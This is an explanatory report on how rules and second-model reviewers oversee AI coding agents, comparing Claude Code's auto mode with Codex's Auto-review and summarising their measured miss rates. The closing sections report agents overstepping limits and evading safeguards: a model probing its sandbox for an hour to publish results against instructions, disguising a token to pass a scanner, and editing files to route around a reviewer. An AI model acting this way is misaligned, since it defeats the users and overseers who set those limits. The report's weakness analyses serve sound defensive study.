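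The comparison is probably biased toward ActGov, because Zhang and colleagues developed it and refined its rules, with human review, on training examples from the same benchmarks. They also had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup. Their result for CaMeL on AgentDojo conflicts with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which reports task performance comparable to that of an undefended agent, and with *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which describes the loss in performance as fairly modest. The adaptation might explain the difference.

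CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn is easier to understand, though the adaptation could have contributed there too. A program written before the agent reads anything can't include steps that the agent discovers only by reading. Alice's to-do list in the Progent example would cause the same problem, because preventing emails from changing the plan blocks Alice as well as an attacker.

ActGov also has difficulty with unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. It completed 22% when they applied the rules developed on AgentDyn to AgentDojo. Anyone who gives an agent new tools would therefore have to expect to write new rules.

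### Who writes the rules

An agent's developers can write one set of rules for all its users. They have the technical skill, but they don't know what each user wants. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate a user who books through a specialist travel service and fail to protect a user who never wants to share passport details.

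Users know their own wishes best, but few could write a rule in AgentSpec's language. Simpler formats exist, such as the user-written policies Yan tested. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let permissions differ between users, and six accept rules in everyday language. Those rules must then be translated into a form software can enforce, usually by a language model.

ShieldAgent is one of these six. It expresses policies in temporal logic, a formal notation for specifying the order in which things must happen, and uses a model to generate the code that enforces them. Michael and Roesner don't count this as deterministic enforcement, because the generated code may vary between runs and planted instructions may influence the model. None of the 21 systems fully combines low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement.

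Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested rules written by OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since surpassed. They gave o1 a description of each agent, some sample rules and, for the coding and robot agents, a tenth of the risky cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. The rules missed some of the rest because o1 had copied its examples too closely. For instance, a rule to protect critical configuration files covered only the files and folders named in the examples.

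Other rules were too broad. When asked to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. For a self-driving car, it wrote a rule that stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. A user who reads "no unsafe pouring" in the settings would have no reason to suspect that the code also forbids watering plants.

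The paper is inconsistent about its overall figures for the robot rules. It reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that nearly all the blocked actions were hazardous but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Elsewhere it describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which contradicts the reported recall.

More recent results are better, at least on familiar tasks. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate τ-bench's retail policy into Agent-C rules. With these rules, an agent running on the small open model Qwen3-8B was as compliant as with handwritten rules and completed the same share of tasks, 42%. They report this only for ordinary retail tasks, not for tasks where customers try to get around the rules.

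The choice of model to write the rules also affects how many tasks the agent completes. Zhang and colleagues had three models write ActGov rules for AgentDyn without human review. Attacks almost never succeeded under any of the three sets, but the agent completed 53% of its tasks with the best set and 28% with the worst.

Even a perfect rule can give the wrong verdict if a model gets the facts wrong. Suppose an ActGov rule blocks payments to accounts that came from untrusted content, and an invoice contains an attacker's account number along with text claiming that the user supplied it earlier. If the model that fills in the form then marks the account as user-provided, the rule will let the payment through. ActGov limits the damage by restricting the model to a few fixed answers, but one wrong answer may be enough to let an attack through. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded in Zhang and colleagues'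 tests, so such errors seldom led to harm there. But those attacks came from the benchmarks, and an attacker who knew about ActGov could write text aimed at the model that fills in the form.

### What deterministic enforcement guarantees

Deterministic enforcement guarantees that the monitor applies the rule as written to every call it receives, using the facts it has. The rule itself may still be incomplete or differ from what the user wanted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing policies by hand is error-prone.

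One of Agent-C's rules formalizes a shop's policy that a refund must go either to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. In the formal version that Kamath and colleagues print, the payment method must match the original or its identifier must contain the text "gift_card". That condition doesn't check whose gift card it is. Unless another rule or the refund tool checks this, a fraudster could have the refund sent to his own gift card, and Agent-C would correctly classify the call as compliant with the rule.

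The authentication rule has a different weakness. It treats a customer as authenticated once the agent has found the account that belongs to an email address, so somebody who knows another customer's email address and order number would pass. The rule is a faithful translation of the shop's policy, which accepts an email address as proof of identity. The weakness is in the policy, so enforcing it more strictly won't help.

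Formal checks can find some of these mistakes. Before anyone deploys an ActGov policy, a solver searches for any combination of field values for which the rules would permit something that a list of safety requirements forbids. If it finds none, the rules satisfy the list. But the solver can't add requirements missing from the list, and it doesn't check whether the values in the form are accurate. The software that enforces the rules may also contain bugs. According to Michael and Roesner, none of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement is correct.

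Some wishes are also hard to turn into rules. A user might tell an agent to clear out an inbox but keep anything important. A rule can protect mail from certain senders, spare anything from the past month, or require approval for every deletion. But ordinary code can't test whether a message is important to the user, so someone or something has to read it and judge.

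## How does a second model judge an agent's actions?

A language model can read the user's request alongside the proposed tool call, so it can judge what ordinary code can't, such as whether "tidy my inbox" permits deleting a particular email. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (in auto mode) and OpenAI's Codex (in Auto-review), can now use a second model to make this judgement in place of the user.

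### Calls that skip the reviewer

Asking a second model about every tool call would be slow and expensive, so Claude Code first sorts the calls with ordinary code. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it checks the user's written rules first. A rule can allow a call, block it or require the user's approval, and in most cases the second model then doesn't review the call.

Some allow rules are so broad that they would make the reviewer pointless. A user tired of approving Python scripts may have allowed every command that begins with `python`, and a Python script can do almost anything. Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run `npm test`. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument that its writer didn't foresee. A separate setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands.

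Claude Code next allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, searching text and navigating code. But it asks the user for permission the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project folder.

Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without review. Anthropic exempts them because developers can inspect them through version control, which stores successive versions of the code. But version control can't restore uncommitted work that the agent has overwritten. The reviewer does check writes to certain protected files, including Git's own records, the agent's configuration and the scripts that run whenever a terminal opens.

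The most destructive deletions bypass the reviewer because almost nobody wants an agent to make them, so there is little for a model to judge. A written rule covers them instead. If Claude Code recognises a command that would delete the user's home directory or the root of the file system, it asks the user directly. In a terminal, it denies the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

The reviewer gets the remaining calls, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and file changes outside the project.

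### A quick filter and a slower check

The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, works from a long prompt. Part of the prompt defines what belongs to the user. By default, this includes only the working folder and the servers its code repository is set up to exchange code with. Other parts list the kinds of action to block and the exceptions to allow.

The prompt tells the reviewer to judge an action by its effects rather than by how the command looks. The reviewer should treat chained commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the script's contents. This partly solves the problem of a hook that receives only the text `python3 setup.py`. The reviewer can find the contents of `setup.py` in the record of tool calls if the agent wrote it earlier in the session. When the script came with a downloaded project, the reviewer doesn't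 have the contents and must rely on its general rule against running code from outside repositories.

In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, the reviewer is instructed to err on the side of blocking and first gives a one-token answer, yes to block or no to allow. A call that passes this filter runs immediately. If the filter flags a call, the same model receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Reasoning takes time and money, so the system uses it only for flagged calls. The second pass can reuse most of the computation from the first because the two prompts differ only at the end.

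The slower check can overturn a block, but it never examines a call that the filter has allowed. The whole system therefore can't catch more dangerous calls than the filter flags. The slower check removes most of the false alarms but also releases a few of the dangerous calls that the filter had flagged.

The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic has also begun to run the review on its own servers, as part of the same requests that drive the agent. If the server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action.

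### Scanning what the agent reads

The result of a tool call may contain a prompt injection. A separate detector on Anthropic's servers scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If a passage looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the detector adds a warning that the agent should treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request.

The suspicious passage stays in the agent's context, so the warning works only if the agent heeds it. Yue's instruction to her email agent had the same weakness. If an injection evades the detector and the agent follows it, the attack still fails unless the reviewer approves the resulting tool call.

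### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups such as file searches) and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of developers' standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the reviewer because an agent can argue for its own actions. It might write "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and the reviewer might accept that. However, the reviewer also can't use the agent's reasoning as evidence, so it would miss a harmful plan that is revealed in the reasoning if the actions look innocent. Anthropic suggests monitoring the reasoning separately to catch such cases.

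An attacker's text usually enters a session through tool results, so withholding them from the reviewer keeps planted instructions away from it. Suppose an agent reads a file with a planted instruction to post the project's `.env` file, which often contains passwords, to an outside address. If the agent tries to do so, the reviewer can still detect that the user never asked for passwords to be sent there, even though it hasn't received the planted text.

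When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer performed worse on a set of overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's account more influence. A reviewer that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Withholding results from the reviewer often leaves it unable to tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Similarly, the folder that `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes depends on the value of a variable. If that value doesn't appear in the reviewer's record, the reviewer blocks the command by default, and the agent has to write out the actual path and try again.

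Anthropic has restored some of this context through channels that an attacker can't easily write to. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself checks the repository's state and passes the result to the reviewer. Developers can also write a hook that attaches a note to a tool result for the reviewer to read.

CLAUDE.md is a riskier channel because it often arrives with the project's code. Anthropic doesn't let auto mode load its settings from the project folder, because a downloaded repository could otherwise grant itself permissions. A malicious CLAUDE.md can't change those settings, but its text still reaches the reviewer.

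### Inferring what the user authorised

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, which can be on the developer's own computer or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

Listing branches changes nothing, so the reviewer needs to check only the deletion. It starts with the block rules, which cover the deletion because it is destructive and irreversible. It then looks for an exception, but none applies. Finally, it checks whether the user authorised the deletion. The request doesn't mention the server or the pattern, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The reviewer should therefore block the command, even though it clearly serves the user's goal.

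Under the reviewer's prompt, whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Likewise, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't authorise the agent to make the fix.

To clear a block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't identify the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. The user has to say something like "force-push this branch." Likewise, the user in the example would have to specify which branches on the server the agent should delete. An approval covers one action unless the user makes clear that it also applies to later ones.

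Anthropic now divides the reviewer's block rules into soft ones, which a user's specific request can override, and hard ones, which it can't. A hard rule blocks sending private code or secrets to an outside party. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users who still want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Users can also prohibit actions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block attempts to upload code, even though its default rules allow them. If a user says to wait for a review before deploying, the agent can't lift the condition by deciding that the review has happened. Yue's order not to delete mail until she said so was this kind of boundary, but a reviewer like this one might not have protected her inbox. It finds boundaries by re-reading the conversation at each check, and Anthropic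 warns that compaction can remove the message that set the boundary, a risk that doesn't apply to a written deny rule.

When the user hasn't addressed an action, the outcome depends on Anthropic's default rules. In March, these rules blocked direct uploads to a repository's main branch. The current rules allow them if they contain nothing sensitive and don't overwrite history. A team that wants a person to approve each upload now has to add a rule requiring it.

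### After a refusal

When the reviewer blocks a call, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. In most sessions, the refusal now gives only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and no written explanation. The agent therefore learns what kind of action to avoid but not which detail caused the block.

An incident at Anthropic shows why the agent needs this instruction. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which would have leaked it. The reviewer blocked this, and auto mode asked the user what to do next.

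False alarms also do less harm when the agent can continue after a refusal. If every refusal ended the session, one mistaken block could ruin hours of work. Instead, the agent usually loses one attempt and finds another way to do the task. The user can also open a list of recent refusals and tell the agent to retry one.

An agent may keep trying variants of a refused action until one is allowed. Claude Code therefore counts refusals, and after three in a row or 20 in a session, it pauses auto mode and asks the user to decide. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

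When Claude Code runs unattended, for example as part of an automated build, there is nobody to ask. In the March design, the program shut down when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job. It also removes a protection that Anthropic had described as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. Each new variant of a blocked action still needs the reviewer's approval, but an unattended agent can now keep submitting variants after reaching a limit.

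### When the agent delegates

An agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. This is a problem for a reviewer that checks the user's messages for authorisation, because the main agent's instructions take the place of those messages in the subagent's session. For example, if a user asks why the tests are slow and the main agent tells a subagent to delete the old test databases, that instruction looks like a direct order from the user.

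Claude Code reviews the main agent's instruction to a subagent before the subagent starts, while the user's original question is still part of the record, and can stop the delegation. As the subagent works, its tool calls go through the same sequence of rules, exemptions and review as the main agent's.

When a subagent finishes, the reviewer also examines its work and final report, since the subagent may have read planted instructions. At this point, the reviewer can only add a warning. The main agent still gets the report, and any harmful action that was not blocked earlier has already happened.

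### Codex reviews only requests to leave the sandbox

Codex uses the operating system's sandbox to limit what the agent can do. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. When it needs more access, it requests approval. Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox's limits stay the same.

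The second agent reviews requests to run a command or edit files outside the sandbox, reach a blocked network address, or open a new website in the browser. It also reviews calls to external tools that need approval. Actions the sandbox already permits run without review.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions. OpenAI trains the main agent to complete tasks, so it may treat a request for approval as another obstacle. The reviewer's only task is to decide whether the action should run.

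In a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280 and a second model reviewed the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. These proportions depend heavily on how strictly an organisation configures its sandbox, and the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were correct.

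OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. Its record includes the messages the agent has shown the user and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore confirm that "job abc123" came from a list of the user's own jobs. But tool results can also carry an attacker's text to the reviewer, and the agent's justifications can reach it too. During testing, people and AI systems at OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report whether they did so through tool results. Anthropic found that extra context made its own reviewer worse, but that may not hold for OpenAI, which uses different models and prompts.

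The verdict depends on both the action's risk and the user's authorisation. OpenAI (2026), describing its own use of Codex, explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. According to an independent blog post, *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), the verdict can include a risk rating from low to critical, a user authorisation rating from unknown to high, and a written rationale.

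After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. It may continue with a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

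| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Calls that remain after written rules and the exemptions for reads and project edits | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and external tool calls that need approval |
| Information | User's messages, tool calls other than lookups, CLAUDE.md, some repository checks | User's messages, agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and results, occasional lookups |
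| Withheld | Agent's prose and tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
| Verdict | Allow or block, usually with the name of the rule | Approve or deny, with a rationale |
| Repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session; unattended runs continue | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| No verdict | Denies the call | Tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe |

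The Codex entries are less certain to be current because they come mainly from documentation dated May 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists further changes to the reviewer's code in November.

The difference in triggers matters most for harm inside the project folder. Suppose an agent runs a script that deletes a subfolder of uncommitted work. In Claude Code, the script is a shell command, so it normally goes to the reviewer, whose default rules block the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. In Codex, the sandbox permits changes to the project folder, so the script runs without review unless a separate rule stops it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a model that hides its intentions could do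 harm inside the sandbox or disguise a harmful request to leave the sandbox.

Codex has the advantage when a reviewer misjudges a command's effects. A script that Codex runs inside the sandbox can't upload files while the network is off, whatever the script contains. Auto mode has no such barrier by itself, but users can combine it with Claude Code's sandbox.

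## Which harmful actions do monitors detect, and which do they miss?

Anthropic found that Claude Code's auto mode missed 5.7% of attempted data leaks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate of 81% for the same product on maintenance tasks with ambiguous instructions. Much of the difference comes from how much of the danger is visible in the tool call. A command to wipe a disk is plainly dangerous, but whether a command to cancel a job is harmful depends on whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague.

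### Plainly destructive commands

A monitor can judge some commands from their text alone, though this takes many rules. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents an open-source monitor with 170 written rules and tests it on 300 labelled actions. For example, deleting a project's downloaded packages counts as harmless, and deleting the root of the file system as dangerous. The test set also includes leaks and changes to system settings, but few of its commands are disguised.

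The counts below follow from Yang's percentages for the 129 dangerous and 133 harmless actions. The correct verdict on the other 38 actions is a warning. A dangerous action counts as missed if the monitor allows it or only warns about it, because the action runs either way. A harmless action counts as flagged if it gets any verdict except "allow".

| Monitor | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
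|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of 50 text patterns | 114 (88%) | 0 |
| AgentTrust's rules | 7 (5%) | 3 (2%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general language model | 3 (2%) | 10 (8%) |
| AgentTrust's rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 1 (1%) | 12 (9%) |
| NeMo Guardrails, using DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 128 (96%) |

The short blocklist missed almost nine in ten dangerous actions because there are far more ways to do damage than its 50 patterns describe. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that Nvidia built for chatbots, caught every dangerous action, but it flagged nearly all actions, dangerous or not. The same language model flagged only 10 harmless actions when used without the toolkit, so the difference must come from the prompt and the way the toolkit handles the model's answers.

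In the table, DeepSeek-V3 missed fewer dangerous actions than AgentTrust, contrary to Yang's claim that AgentTrust improves on it in every respect. AgentTrust did raise fewer false alarms, and its rules take about two milliseconds, while DeepSeek-V3 takes more than a second. AgentTrust's results are probably too favorable, because Yang labeled this set and used it to develop the rules.

A model reviewer can miss even an obviously dangerous command. In a study with paid testers, Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions, and auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%). Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so the 116 misses could come from a few commands that the reviewer repeatedly misjudged.

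Anthropic also reports a case from its own work in which auto mode flagged harmful commands before they ran. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (small units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic chose this case as an example of auto mode working, so it shows that a monitor can prevent such harm but not how often one does.

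### Data leaks

To test whether auto mode catches leaks, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data outside the user's environment. Some posted sensitive data to a web address, some uploaded code to an untrusted server, and others put passwords into a link. Many were disguised. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the 1,000 attempts, about a third of its miss rate on real overreach.

Leaks may be easier to catch because the data's destination often appears in the call. Users also rarely ask an agent to send passwords to an unfamiliar address, so the reviewer is less likely to mistake something a user said for permission. But these leak attempts were synthetic, and real ones may look more like ordinary work.

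OpenAI's Auto-review did even better on its own synthetic test. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 99.3% of actions in which a prompt injection led the agent to run external code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% across all attack categories, which also included destructive deletions and data tampering.

Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these actions because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the labels were too strict, and the true miss rate is lower than 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate how much the rates could vary by chance.

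The text of a command doesn't always show whether it will leak data. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but the same upload to a public repository could expose company secrets. Anthropic has since added a check on whether the destination is public, private or trusted, and rules about which kinds of information may go where.

Anthropic added this context in response to a two-week test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

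The new version caught about half of these held-out attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This may slightly overstate the improvement because Anthropic had used some of these attacks to improve the reviewer. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss just under 8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%).

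Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses. For the same reason, the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real overreach in March. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger reviewer blocks more harmless calls.

### Obfuscated commands and hidden effects

The shell, the program that runs text commands, accepts many abbreviated or encoded versions of the same command, so a rule that looks for the familiar version misses the others. AgentTrust therefore rewrites each command in plainer forms without running it, applies its rules to every form, and keeps the most severe verdict.

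Yang tested the benefit of the rewriting step on a second set of 630 actions, 344 of them dangerous and about 95 obfuscated. AgentTrust's rules missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions with the step and 15.7% without it, a difference of about 32 actions. When Yang had DeepSeek-V3 examine everything the rules hadn't blocked, the miss rate fell to 0.3%, or one action, but the share of harmless actions flagged rose from 2.1% to 4.8%.

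The miss rate would probably be higher on new commands, because when AgentTrust missed an action in this set for lack of a rule, Yang added the rule and kept the action in the test. People and agents can also find ways around a monitor, so nobody should expect the miss rate on a fixed test set to hold against a determined attacker.

Rewriting a command doesn't help when the danger is in a file the command runs, as with `python3 setup.py`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Caper, a monitor that runs each command before judging it.

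Before running an agent's command, Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace. It runs the command with the network off and records which files change, which secrets the command reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was blocked.

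Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an apparently ordinary tool deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe tool. With Caper, the harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. With six existing systems, most of which judge only text, the harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. Monitors that relied on text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither, as expected when the text is identical.

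Auto mode was one of the six systems, but the researchers replaced Anthropic's reviewer model with one from OpenAI and used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so its result may not apply to the product people use. They also designed the test themselves and ran each task once. Caper can't try out an email or a payment, because restoring a snapshot doesn't undo either.

### Overreach in ordinary work

To measure how well auto mode detects overreach, Anthropic collected 52 real actions from its employees' sessions. In each case, the employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode let through nine of them (17%).

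With only 52 cases, chance could have changed this result considerably. If the cases were a random sample of overreach, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9% to 30%, compared with about 4% to 7% for the 1,000 synthetic leaks.

The 52 cases include only overreach that somebody noticed, and unnoticed overreach may be harder for a reviewer to detect too. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first of the reviewer's two stages, so the reviewer may do worse on new cases. Both problems suggest that the true miss rate is above 17%. Anthropic tried to lower the rate by changing the reviewer's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

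Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. The two companies used different test cases, so this doesn't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% is a rough estimate of its false-positive rate, but it is probably too high because users sometimes approve actions they shouldn't.

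Readers can also use Anthropic's published rates to calculate how the slower second stage of auto mode's reviewer handles the calls that the quick filter flags.

| Test set | Flagged by the first stage | Still blocked after the second | Share of flagged calls released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 93.4% | 83% | 11% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | 98.2% | 94.3% | 4% |

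For harmless calls, the share released is (8.5 − 0.4) / 8.5, or about 95%. For overreach, it is (93.4 − 83) / 93.4, or about 11%. In other words, about one in nine dangerous calls that the filter correctly flags still goes through. (The first-stage figure of 93.4% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous calls are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 of them are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch about 9 dangerous calls but block about 850 harmless ones. Auto mode, which uses both stages, would catch about 8 and block about 40 harmless ones, so roughly one block in six would be correct. If only one of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, auto mode would still block about 40 harmless ones, and only about one block in 50 would be correct.

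### Overreach under ambiguous instructions

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on requests that are clear about the goal but vague about its limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many targets they cover and how much is at stake.

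For each prompt, the researchers defined which targets the user had authorised. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`, which isn't the user's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the tasks in isolated test environments with auto mode on. It attempted 253 changes, and Claude Opus judged whether each one stayed within the authorised targets. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

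Of the 253 changes, 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval: 74% to 87%).

In 51 of the 115 misses, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. In one example, the reviewer blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent could remove the same job by editing `jobs.json`, the file that listed the jobs. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate evasion, because the agent often failed to find the usual command and used the tools it had.

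The test environment probably exaggerates this problem. Its files stood in for a cluster or storage service, but editing a local list wouldn't cancel a job on most real systems. The problem is more realistic for teams that keep server configuration in project files. Even then, someone usually has to run a command to apply the change, which gives the reviewer another chance to catch it.

The file edits account for only a small part of the gap between 17% and 81%. The reviewer missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorised changes it examined. If it had also examined the file edits and missed them at the same rate, the overall miss rate would have been 70% instead of 81%.

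The reviewer also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised changes it examined (32%). It blocked 30% of unauthorised changes, so its verdicts were practically useless for telling the two apart. However, 13 of the 22 false alarms came from service restarts, where the agent raised the count by retrying blocked commands one by one.

This poor result makes sense because the reviewer doesn't receive tool results, so it had no list of who owned which job. It seems to have relied on general signs of risk instead. Auto mode blocked 35% of authorised changes on production systems, compared with 9% on less important systems. It also blocked more unauthorised changes on production systems, but still only 25%, compared with 12% on less important ones.

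Ji and colleagues also suggest that the reviewer catches broad actions more easily than precise ones. Auto mode missed 94% of unauthorised changes when the prompt named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range. The evidence is weak because the printed confidence intervals for these two rates overlap, although the researchers state that they don't, and because differences between the tasks explain part of the trend.

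The 17% and 81% rates can both be right because they describe different actions. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and were noticeable enough for someone to object. AmPermBench deliberately places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, often with nearly identical names, and counts any change to the wrong one as a miss. An agent will rarely face such choices on a personal project but may face them every day when working for the administrator of a shared cluster. Neither figure is a general miss rate for auto mode, and Ji and colleagues reject a direct comparison.

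AmPermBench describes the product as it was in April 2026. The reviewer now runs on a newer model, and Anthropic has added hard block rules and the checks on upload destinations and uncommitted work. These changes may help with code branches and leaks, but they don't give the reviewer information about who owns a cluster job, and most edits inside the project folder still skip review. More people also depend on the reviewer now, because auto mode has become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

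### Harm spread over several steps

A monitor that judges each action separately can approve every action in a harmful sequence. To catch such sequences, AgentTrust compares a session's history with seven known patterns, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. When Yang switched this feature off, the miss rates didn't change on either test set. The tests presented each action on its own, so the feature had no sequences to detect and its value remains unknown.

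Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on whole sessions from the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark. They counted a session as detected if Auto-review would have rejected any of its actions. By this measure, Auto-review detected 96.1% of the sessions. This is an easier standard than catching each dangerous action, because a rejection counts even if the agent has already done some of the damage.

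OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes employees' use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, they told it to post the results of an experiment only on the company's Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results publicly on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in it and found one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the results, and six later record submissions cite the submission.

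In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an access token. The model then got the token past the scanner by disguising it, and described this as a workaround in both its reasoning and its messages to the user. A monitor that could read those messages would have had strong evidence of the model's intention, while one that received only the commands would have had to infer it.

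A given miss rate is also more dangerous when an agent keeps trying. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of dangerous attempts and an agent tries three versions of the same action. If the verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one version got through would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real chance is probably lower, because a monitor that blocks one version tends to block similar ones. The added risk is still a good reason to limit the number of attempts, as both Claude Code and Codex do in interactive sessions.

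OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The monitor doesn't have to recognise the first step as harmful, but it can't undo the steps that ran before the pause.

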